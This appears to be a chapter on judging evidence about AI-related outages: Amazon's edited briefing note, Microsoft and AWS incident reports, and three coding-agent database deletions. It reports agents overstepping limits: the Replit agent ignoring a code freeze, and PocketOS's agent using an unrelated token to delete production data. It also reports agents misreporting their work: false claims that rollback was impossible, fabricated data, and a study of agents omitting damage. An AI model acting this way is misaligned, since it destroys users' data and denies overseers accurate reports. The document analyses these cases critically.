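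A genuine document shows what someone inside the company believed, or was prepared to write, on a certain date. Its value as evidence of what happened depends on how the author knew. The order figures probably came from Amazon's sales systems, which would have recorded the drop regardless of what anyone thought had caused it. The phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" is a diagnosis, and the published excerpts do not include the evidence for it. The author may have read the technical review of every incident, or may have heard colleagues mention AI in connection with several of them.

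The briefing note existed within five days of the 5 March outage, when some of the technical reviews were probably unfinished. A briefing note serves to start a discussion, and it may list suspected factors for the meeting to examine. A completed review under Correction of Error, Amazon's formal procedure for learning from incidents, should set out what failed and why. Amazon cited this procedure in its post about Kiro, but none of the reviews of the March outages has become public.

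The briefing note has one advantage over a press statement, which is that its author was writing for colleagues who could check the claims. Naming AI as a factor also went against Amazon's commercial interest, so the author is less likely to have invented the problem. But a manager who wanted money for new safeguards, or who disliked the push for AI, would have had their own reason to list AI as a factor.

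Even if many incidents involved AI-assisted changes, that would not show that AI had made incidents more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers use AI for 80 of every 100 changes and that it has no effect on the risk of failure. About 80 of every 100 faulty changes would still be AI-assisted. As in the Kiro case, detecting an effect requires comparing failure rates with and without AI, and the published excerpts contain no such comparison.

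The statement that safeguards for AI tools were incomplete is strong evidence that Amazon saw a risk, but it is not evidence of what happened on 2 or 5 March. An executive could accurately write it before the tools had caused any outage.

### Whether the deletion was concealment

Fortune's articles differ on which newsroom discovered the deletion. On 12 March, Roytburg credited the Financial Times and wrote that it had viewed both versions of the document. Six days later, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, wrote that CNBC and the Financial Times had both viewed internal documents, but credited CNBC with reporting the deletion. The HR Digest also credits CNBC. Both newsrooms may have seen both versions and be able to vouch for the change, but if only one did, the deletion has a single source.

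Amazon had a motive to hide the reference. It was projecting $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 amid heavy investment in AI, and it had just spent several weeks defending Kiro. Quinn says that AWS normally handles an outage with a short notice and sometimes a technical summary, and that he cannot recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. After reporters mentioned AI, Amazon published two posts disputing news coverage in three weeks. A company this sensitive about the subject might well remove an awkward line from a widely read document. The line was also relevant to the meeting's purpose, so its removal left engineers without a possible explanation for the outages.

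The deletion may also have been innocent. People circulate drafts so that others can correct them, and most corrections arrive in the hours before a meeting. If a colleague had checked the incidents and found AI tooling in only one, the line presenting AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend would have been misleading, and deleting it would have been good practice. The deletion would also have concealed little, because staff had already seen the earlier version and Amazon told the public about the AI tool and the outdated wiki the day after the meeting.

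Business Insider's report drew on internal documents that named Q in connection with the 2 March outage. These are evidence that Amazon had not removed AI from its internal explanation of the outages only if staff wrote them after the deletion. Nothing about Amazon's intentions can be inferred from them if they were written earlier.

The deletion alone does not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true, since an editor may remove a line because it is unproven and also be glad it is gone. The document's edit history would help, especially if it showed whether the change came before or after the Financial Times asked Amazon for comment. A deletion made within an hour of a reporter's call would look like an attempt to manage publicity, while one made the previous evening, with a note saying that only one incident had involved AI, would look like fact-checking. Until such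 evidence appears, a fair account would record that an early version named AI-assisted changes, that someone removed the reference, and that the reason is unknown.

### Corrections and silent edits

Amazon complained in its post that other outlets had repeated false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions", but did not say which assertions had been corrected. They could have concerned AI-written code, AWS, the approval rule or a minor detail, and each would affect the newspaper's account differently. A correction about the approval rule, for example, would not affect the reporting on the briefing note.

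According to Amazon, the newspaper originally claimed that AI-written code had caused several outages. Rogelberg summarized the same reporting more loosely, saying that some of the outages were "a result of the use of AI coding features". A reader would need both the original and corrected wording of the article to judge whether Amazon rebutted the report or an exaggerated version of it.

Amazon also appears to have changed its post without announcing it. On 12 March, Roytburg quoted the post as blaming advice that "an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* also quoted the words "an agent". In a copy of the post saved on 26 April, the advice comes from "an AI tool", with no notice of an edit. The two outlets could have taken the phrase from an emailed statement, since AWS's emailed statement about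 Kiro had differed slightly from its published post. However, Roytburg attributes the words to the blog post, so a later edit is more likely.

The new wording doesn't change the AI's causal role, since in both versions it gave advice and a person acted on it. But the wording affects how others classify the incident, because "AI tool", unlike "agent", could mean a simple search assistant. Someone compiling agent incidents from the April text might pass over this one, though they might have included it in March.

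Amazon may have had a good reason for the change. "Agent" may have been technically wrong, or someone may have worried that readers would think it meant a human support agent. Amazon may also not have wanted to associate an outage with a word it uses to sell products. A dated note explaining the edit would have let readers judge. When an AWS spokesperson gave GeekWire new information about the Kiro report, GeekWire marked the addition as an update. Companies do not always mark their changes, so a researcher who quotes a company statement should save a dated copy of the page in case the wording at the link later changes.

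## Companies' own technical reports, and denials that AI was involved

Amazon kept its internal reviews of the March outages private, but cloud companies often publish a post-incident report after a large failure. Two such reports cover the AWS outage of October 2025 and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Neither company blamed a coding agent, and Microsoft explicitly denied that AI was involved. The two cases can therefore be used to test how far a detailed company account can support such a denial.

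### How a company writes a post-incident report

Responders usually start the report during the outage by noting what they see and try. Once service is restored, engineers build a timeline from monitoring data, deployment records and chat messages. They test their explanation, ideally by reproducing the fault, and list repairs. Managers, lawyers and press officers typically read the text before customers do.

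Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reprints a preliminary report from Microsoft, with sections on the effect on users, scope, start and end times, root cause, actions taken and repairs. Microsoft posts reviews for Azure, its cloud computing platform, on a public page, *Azure status history*. Microsoft gives Microsoft 365 reports to customers through their administration portal, so most other people read republished copies.

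Companies often write these reports to a deadline. After an outage in October 2025, Microsoft's customer notice *MO1181369* (2025) promised a preliminary report within two business days and a final one five business days after the company closed the incident. The preliminary report therefore contains what engineers believe after a few days, which may still change.

A company statement commits the company to much less than a technical report does. The Stack (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a disruption in December 2025 on a "recent policy change that impacted service traffic balancing" and gave no details, so customers can't test the explanation. Status pages can also mislead. Neowin's *After Cloudflare outage, Microsoft 365 is now down as files become unusable* (2025) noted that Microsoft's page listed "everything up and running" while the company was investigating a fault with files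 in Copilot, its AI assistant.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows update made specifically for these servers. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which tasks queue for a shared resource that only one can use at a time. Under heavy load, the contention exhausted a server's processor and memory until it stopped responding. The effect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

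Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. The defect had done no visible harm before the conditions coincided. Both were necessary for the incident, but it's reasonable for Microsoft to emphasize the defect, since maintenance and daily peaks will recur.

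The failure then spread from server to server. According to Office Watch, nearly 14 percent of server capacity was already out of action. If the remaining servers shared the traffic evenly, each carried about 16 percent more than usual. When one locked up, the system automatically sent its traffic to the others, which raised their load and locked them up too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent had stopped responding. Barriers that should have confined the failure to one region failed, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

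Engineers usually recover from a bad update by undoing it. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that they restored the "last known good" configuration across the whole network during Azure's October 2025 outage. In November 2026 the bad change was months old, and Charles Lamanna, the executive who gave Microsoft's public explanation, wrote that the normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse it. Waiting traffic immediately overloaded the servers that engineers restarted. They had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour, and they started installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, bringing servers back in batches.

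365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that the repairs planned in Microsoft's final report run into 2027 and that some have no date; customers can hold Microsoft to those that do.

### What outsiders could check

Microsoft's explanation changed several times in eight days. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams* (2026) reported the first version, and Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry"* (2026) reported the second.

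| Date | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Servers failed automated health checks |
| 13 November | A fault in an earlier network capacity upgrade, which surfaced after a recent network change |
| 15 November | A defect in a July Windows update, combined with extra Teams traffic and capacity lost to an unrelated issue |
| 20 November | The same defect, combined with extra Teams traffic, peak demand and capacity lost to planned maintenance |

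The failed health checks were a symptom, so that version is compatible with the later ones. The second version, a "capacity upgrade", is harder to reconcile with them. The phrase may have been a loose description of the newer servers where the defect was worse, or Microsoft may have had the wrong explanation at that point. The last change is smaller but affects how a reader judges the company, because an unexpected fault is bad luck, whereas Microsoft chooses when to do maintenance. The two descriptions could still refer to the same event, for example if the maintenance went wrong.

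Customers could test Microsoft's claims about the outage's effects. Office Watch, relying on the preliminary report, told readers that incoming messages had not bounced. The final report contradicted this. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), quoting Neowin, reports that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and that their senders received failure notices. Anyone who had received such a notice could have corrected the earlier account. Microsoft did not reveal how many messages were affected, and outsiders cannot count them.

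Microsoft also disclosed in the final report that a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery had run late. Customers would have found the delay hard to notice, so the public depended on Microsoft to report it.

An outage's duration depends on where someone measures it. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026), who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, says that email began reaching his organization again after nearly 18 hours, while Microsoft counted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Both can be right, because engineers restored regions at different times. Redmond also noticed that one of Microsoft's incident records showed a start time about six hours too early, apparently by mistake, so a catalogue that copied it would overstate the outage by about a quarter.

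Saved notices let readers check when a company told its customers about a problem. The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026) republishes the notices that the university receives and refreshes them every 15 minutes. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, traced Microsoft's posts on X and found that the company declared an earlier Teams problem fully mitigated at 9:09 a.m. Pacific time on 12 November. According to the final report, the much larger email outage had started 49 minutes earlier. Microsoft acknowledged that its first notice to customers came about 20 minutes after the widespread effects began.

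Outsiders had much less evidence about the mechanism, because they could not inspect the gateway software or rerun its load tests. Their only independent view came from internal memos that Reuters reviewed, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). One executive described a "fog of war" in which responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and struggled to keep track of their hypotheses and decisions. This confusion could explain the early misstatements, and it is also a reason to be careful with any firm claim Microsoft made during those two days, including its denial that AI was involved.

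### What Microsoft denied

On 13 November Microsoft wrote about its outage, in a post on X that Windows Central reproduced, "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents." The same day, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) linked the outage to the worry that AI agents write code faster than engineers can review or understand it.

Microsoft's wording is broad, since "AI / agents" seems to cover both AI in general and agents in particular, and "not related" excludes more than "not caused by". The Windows Central headline narrowed it to a denial that AI had caused the outage, and the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post narrowed it to a denial about "AI agents". A reader of the Reuters version might think Microsoft had left open whether AI wrote the faulty code.

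Microsoft's denial is weak evidence about who or what wrote the July Windows update, even though its broad wording seems to cover the update. When Microsoft issued the denial, it was blaming a network capacity upgrade and had not yet publicly named the Windows update. An engineer who believed the network upgrade was at fault could have ruled out AI without checking who or what had written the Windows update.

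Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial after the final report. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 22 November, the presenter asks whether AI played a role, and Smith replies that the outage "was not linked to AI". Microsoft had identified the defect by then, which makes his denial stronger evidence than the earlier one. His statement would be false on any ordinary reading if an AI tool had written the faulty lines. But Smith gave no basis for it, and he may have been repeating the earlier denial without having asked how the code was written. Microsoft's explanations of the defect, as Constantin and Office Watch relate them, cover what it did and why testing missed it, but not how engineers wrote the code.

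The denial looks different for each of the causal roles that AI can have in an incident:

- **An agent acted.** Microsoft denied this, and its account describes a complete sequence in which ordinary automation moved the traffic. The excerpts from the internal memos are consistent with that account.
- **AI gave advice that an engineer followed.** The general wording covers this, but Microsoft gave no specific evidence.
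- **AI wrote the faulty code.** The general wording covers this too. Evidence would have to come from the history of the July update, including any records of AI tools used to write or review it.

The third possibility is not far-fetched for code from July 2026, since Microsoft sells AI coding tools and its engineers use them, but there is no positive evidence for it. The outage should not count as an AI incident, and a careful record would list AI authorship of the update as denied in general terms, without published evidence.

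Smith also described a less direct way AI can contribute to outages. Silverman (2026), in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, quotes him as saying that AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find, which forces organizations to patch faster and leaves less time for testing. He was speaking of outages in general and did not say that the July update was a hurried security patch. If it was, the outage might not have happened without AI, even if people wrote every line of the update, but that connection would be too distant for most purposes.

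### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's published summary of its October 2025 outage is more specific about mechanism. The trouble began when DynamoDB, a database service on which many others depend, became unreachable in northern Virginia. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS maintains these addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, draws up plans that list the addresses to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. According to AWS, the failure unfolded as follows:

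1. One Enactor, applying an old plan, ran unusually slowly.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by now that check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the service disappeared with it.

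This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the outcome depends on the timing of two processes. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards.

As AWS describes them, the Planner and the Enactors follow fixed rules, and none of the four steps in the published sequence requires a decision by a language model. If the sequence is accurate, no coding agent caused the outage by acting. Press coverage of Kiro four months later made it easy to suspect AI here as well, because "automation" can be read as meaning an AI agent.

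Readers cannot tell from the sequence who or what wrote the faulty code. Any code older than AI coding tools must be human work, but AWS called its defect "latent" without dating it. Microsoft dated its defect to a month when such tools were in wide use, so the date does not rule out AI.

### Why a company might tell the truth, and why it might not

Microsoft could compare each server's failure with its load, hardware and installed updates, and could test whether restoring the old code fixed the problem. The recovery was an imperfect test, because engineers also brought the servers back gradually, which would have helped whatever the cause.

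Microsoft also has money at stake, because a longer official outage strengthens customers' claims for service credits. Millward reports that customers usually have to request these credits when service falls short of the agreed level, and that Microsoft decides who is eligible and for how much. In a 30-day month, Microsoft's figure for the November outage works out to 96.7 percent availability, compared with about 97.5 percent based on Redmond's experience. Microsoft published the longer duration, so it does not seem to have understated this outage in its own favour.

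The investment firm William Blair was more concerned about possible damage to Microsoft's reputation than about the short-term cost, and some customers of one reseller asked about moving to Google. These pressures can encourage companies to disclose what happened. Resellers publicly called for a transparent report, and a company that gives them a vague one may lose business. A false technical account is also risky when thousands of employees know parts of the story and some show memos to reporters.

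Microsoft has a specific commercial interest in denying that AI was involved. It sells Copilot and other AI products, and Lamanna is the executive in charge of Copilot and agents. According to the memos in The Jerusalem Post, the company also plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose future failures. Admitting that AI had helped cause this outage would have hurt both the products and the plan. The denial may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want evidence for it.

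Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more trust than those that flatter it. Microsoft admitted to unsuitable load tests, late notice and bounced email, none of which helps its sales, so its account of the main mechanism is probably honest. Its denial that AI was involved doesn't automatically deserve the same trust, because a company that is candid about engineering failures may still be guarded about a commercial subject.

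Companies can also disclose a problem long after they know about it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) criticizes Microsoft over a nine-month gap in the data reaching one of its security products. Microsoft fixed the gap on 30 November 2025 but did not tell customers until 16 March 2026. A company has to explain itself within days after an email outage that, by Constantin's account, affects 74 countries, but it can choose when to mention a fault that nobody else has noticed. An agent's mistake that colleagues quietly repair would usually go unnoticed by outsiders too, so published reports probably over-represent dramatic failures.

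### Blameless review and private evidence

Many engineers would object to publishing everything. In 2012 John Allspaw, who then ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for "blameless" reviews. He said that engineers who expect punishment will hide details, and the company will then fail to learn how the accident happened. In a blameless review, the people involved describe what they did, what they knew and why it seemed sensible, without fear of losing their jobs. Confidentiality makes this easier. An engineer might tell ten colleagues that she approved an agent's command without reading it, but she would be less likely to say so in a public report. Because Microsoft's memos leaked, the next ones may well be less frank.

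The objection is that customers bear the losses and never see the evidence. A company that keeps its full review private can publish only the parts that suit it, and outsiders can't tell whether the omissions protect an engineer or a product. Amazon strayed far from the blameless ideal when it responded to the Kiro report by citing "user error" while keeping its internal review private.

The case for confidentiality is also weaker for a coding agent than for an engineer, because publishing an agent's mistakes will not make it less likely to report later ones. The agent's transcript does contain the engineer's instructions, and publishing those in full could expose her to the blame that the review is meant to avoid. But a company can remove names and summarize the instructions while disclosing which commands the agent ran, under what permissions, and whether anyone approved them. For faulty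 code, it could disclose whether an AI tool wrote or reviewed the change without identifying the engineer who accepted it.

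## Accounts by the people affected, and by the agent itself

Jason Lemkin, Alexey Grigorev and Jer Crane each lost a production database to a coding agent and described the loss publicly soon afterwards. They disclosed commands, times and parts of their conversations with the agent, which is much more about the agent's role than Amazon disclosed in its statements. All three recovered their data, though Lemkin and Crane began posting before they knew they would recover it. Both also took some of their facts from the agent.

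### Replit, July 2025

Lemkin, an investor, runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* follows his posts about Replit's agent from 13 July, his fourth day of using it. On 17 July he complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false reports. On 18 July he announced that it had deleted the application's production database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates his discovery of the loss to 18 July. But his post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), describes the events as happening "yesterday", so the deletion probably happened on the 17th.

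Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze therefore consisted only of instructions in his conversation with the agent.

Most of the published detail came from the agent's replies to Lemkin. According to these replies, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking, wiped the records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, and "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The agent also replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's introductory guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

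Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. He said that Replit had backups and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used one database for previewing, testing and production at the time, and began to separate them after the incident.

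Masad's confirmation matters because Lemkin's own later comments about the deletion are ambiguous, and Replit, which ran the database, could check. Lemkin told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that he would have found out it was wrong if he had challenged it. Read literally, this casts doubt on whether the agent had deleted anything. Lemkin probably meant the agent's claim that the data was gone for good, but a reader could not be sure from his words alone.

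Masad did not confirm the number of records, the command or the panic. NDTV (2025) quotes his promise of a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so he was writing before Replit had finished investigating. The record counts apparently came from the agent, since the odd plus sign in "1,196+" appears both in its reply and in SaaStr's account. The command's name is little evidence of what it did, because `npm run` executes whatever the project has defined under the name given. In many projects `db:push` changes the database's structure to match the code, which can delete data where the two differ.

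Lemkin inferred that the agent had lied to him about the rollback. If the agent lacked documentation on whether Replit supported rollbacks, it could have given a confident wrong answer without intending to deceive him. Missing documentation is a poorer explanation for the agent's false claim that it had destroyed every version, because that claim was about its own actions.

The harm was also smaller than "deleted our production database" suggests. SaaStr says it was still building the application and mentions no outside customer who lost service. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time he had spent building before the deletion.

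### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose online courses store students' homework and projects on a platform hosted by AWS. He wanted to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS and manage it through the same Terraform setup. Claude Code's output had advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives this sequence for the night of 26 February:

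1. At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the live systems and began to create everything from scratch.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line program. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, with its state file, to the new computer.
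4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to him, and he let it continue.
6. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted everything listed in the old state file, including the course platform's database, network and servers. The automated backups disappeared with the database.

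*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), which opens with all three incidents, calls the state file "stale". That word could mislead, because the old file caused the damage by correctly listing the live platform. The file it replaced would have covered only what Terraform had created that evening.

Grigorev saw for himself that the platform was down, and then that the database and its backups were missing from the AWS console. An event list showed that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he could not open the backup. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and AWS staff found a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) that he could not see. They restored the database about a day after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

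He did not notice the fourth step at the time, so he must have worked it out afterwards, but he does not explain how. He could have read back through the session or asked the agent, and the session would be much better evidence than the agent's answer. He also took the agent's word that it had correctly identified the duplicates. When he asked where the database was, the agent replied that it was gone. This matched what he had already seen in the console, so that fact does not depend on the agent.

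AWS's staff told Grigorev that the request had instructed AWS to delete everything, including backups. AWS is the best source on this because it had its own records and no reason to protect the agent, but Grigorev is the one reporting what its staff found. His account is still fairly convincing because he published it after the recovery, when he knew the final loss, and wrote that the incident was "my fault".

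Later summaries often left out the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a machine-written catalogue entry dated 7 March, states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", although AWS had restored it a week earlier. Tom's Hardware's headline mentioned the destroyed records but not their recovery. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* places his account in March, when he published it, and a compiler could easily mistake that for the date of the deletion. Fortune named a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That was the first error, but Grigorev also blamed his reliance on the agent, backups he had never fully tested and a database that was too easy to delete.

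### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he blamed the deletion of his data on both Cursor, whose coding agent he was using with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. He posted on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Leib (2026) dates it a day later in an ABC News story, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

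According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a code that authorizes a program to use a service. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and had left it in a file unrelated to the task. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which within nine seconds deleted the storage volume that held the production database. Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

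On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, and rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct recent bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Several publications described this as a 30-hour outage, among them Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's "30+ hours" was the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. When he wrote that, his customers were already working again from the old copy, with three months of records missing. His post does not give the length of the interruption. The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent’s Confession After Deleting a Firm’s Entire Database* (2026) reports that restoring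 the old copy took more than two days. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's post, which described the restoration as finished on the day after the deletion.

Railway recovered the data that weekend. Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of his connecting with Crane, which excludes the wait of more than a day before the two men connected.

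Railway then published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab confirms that a user's token, stored on the customer's machine, had authorized the deletion of a production volume. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly to its API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay. A reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms both the change and the earlier difference between the dashboard and the API.

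| Crane's claim | His basis for it | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| A request deleted a production volume | The command, which he published, and the missing data | Confirmed |
| The token could do far more than manage web addresses | The deletion itself | Confirmed: it covered the whole account |
| An agent sent the request | His use of Cursor | Repeated, but the API treated it like any other request |
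| The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch | The session, the agent's reply, or both | No records of its own |
| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's reply | No records of its own |
| The backups were gone | Railway's documentation and its silence about recovery | They looked unavailable; Railway recovered the data |

Crane and Railway still disagree about how far a token can be limited. Crane wrote that nobody could limit one to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong about environments, but may have been right about operations, since no token on Abdelwahab's list lets a customer allow changes to web addresses and forbid deletions.

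The other disagreement is about the backups. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. He does not say which kind Railway used. If it used the disaster backups, Crane may have been right that his ordinary backups were gone.

Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it chose to do so as a step towards fixing something else. He presumably learned this from Crane, since Railway's records could hardly show it. Abdelwahab says the API handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from an ordinary script. The Guardian reports that Crane was monitoring the agent as it deleted the data, which would make him an eyewitness, although Crane's own post does not mention this. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to confirm what the agent did, but Tom's Hardware had seen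 no statement from either when it reported the recovery.

### Why a confession is not a record

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The reply included the line "I violated every principle I was given", and he presented it as the agent's written statement on the record. Many newspapers based their headlines on it.

A language model produces such a reply by continuing a text made up of its standing instructions, the conversation, any commands and results still in the session, and finally the user's question. It has no separate log of why it chose an earlier command. If the reply names a command, the model may be copying from the session, in which case the statement is only as accurate as the copy. If the reply gives a reason, the model is composing an explanation that fits the visible text and resembles explanations people have written. Live Science's *'I violated every principle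 I was given'* makes the same point about Crane's agent and adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they produce what seems likely to please the user.

The wording of the question therefore matters. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, and the reply repeated his accusation almost word for word. When he prompted it to rate the damage, it gave a score of 95 out of 100, though no such scale existed before he asked. The agent's replies also referred to "months of work", though Lemkin had been building the application for nine days. A person who had wrecked a colleague's project might well say they had panicked and destroyed months of work, and a model trained on human writing can generate the same sentence whether or not it is true.

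The PocketOS reply has a similar flaw. It quotes a rule against destructive git commands, but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had sent its request to Railway, so the rule did not literally apply. The reply stretches the rule to cover the deletion by calling it far worse than the git commands the rule names. This may be a sensible reading of what the rule's author wanted, but Crane cited the reply as proof that the agent had listed the exact rules it broke.

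The agent also wrote in its reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Abdelwahab offers a different explanation, that agents often have no working distinction between staging and production. Either could be right, and a statement generated after the event isn't enough to establish which. An investigator could question several copies of the same session, asking some why the deletion was reckless and others why it was reasonable. If the explanation changed with the question, it would be weak evidence about the cause. A consistent explanation would be somewhat better evidence, though a model can also repeat the same wrong explanation.

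Text that an agent generated before it acted deserves more weight than an explanation it gives afterward. Grigorev, for example, quotes the agent's announcement that it would use `terraform destroy`. The agent wrote this before the damage, so neither the loss nor an angry question could have influenced it. The announcement was also part of the text from which the model generated the command. It may leave out the deciding reason for the choice, but it shows that Grigorev had a chance to intervene.

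People's memories of an agent's words can also change over time. In his own post, Grigorev paraphrases the agent's answer as a plain statement that the database was gone. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, the answer is "Oh, sorry, your database is gone." Only the session transcript would show whether the agent apologized.

Agents also fail to report damage. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models routine tasks on test databases, 9,468 times in their main experiment, and used a program to compare each agent's report with what had happened to the data. In at least 20 percent of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account, usually because it reached its limit of 15 turns before reporting. At least 4 percent of the reports that agents did write omitted or denied the change to the data. Both figures are minimums because the program missed some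 misleading reports. The models were much smaller than the one Crane used, so the rates may not apply to larger models, and the experiment did not test agents' explanations of why they acted. Still, the results suggest that operators should not treat a report that mentions no damage as evidence that nothing broke.

An agent's reply can still be a useful lead. If it names a command, a file and a token, an investigator can check each of them against logs that the agent did not write. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly warned readers that the chatbot had self-reported some of the details.

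### What the victims knew and what they wanted

The people affected usually know better than anyone what they lost, but they know less about why the system allowed it. Lemkin had not realized that his preview and production versions shared a database, and SaaStr accepts part of the blame for this. Crane did not know what his token could do. He also called Claude Opus 4.6 the best model on the market, though The Guardian notes that Anthropic had released a newer version eight days before the deletion. Even Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, did not expect the backups to disappear with the database.

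People affected by an incident are also likely to overstate the loss if they write during the emergency. Lemkin at first repeated the agent's claim that nobody could recover the data. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Both men honestly reported what they then had reason to believe, but a record that quotes only their first posts will be wrong about the extent of the harm.

Crane had the clearest motive to shift blame. He had contacted lawyers and invited reporters to write to him, and he devoted most of his post to the failings of Cursor and Railway. He wrote little about why a powerful token was in a file the agent could read. A commenter on the online forum Hacker News quoted a notice on PocketOS's website that attributed the disruption to "an infrastructure incident" at a service provider. A commenter's quotation is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, PocketOS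 initially gave its customers an explanation that did not mention the agent.

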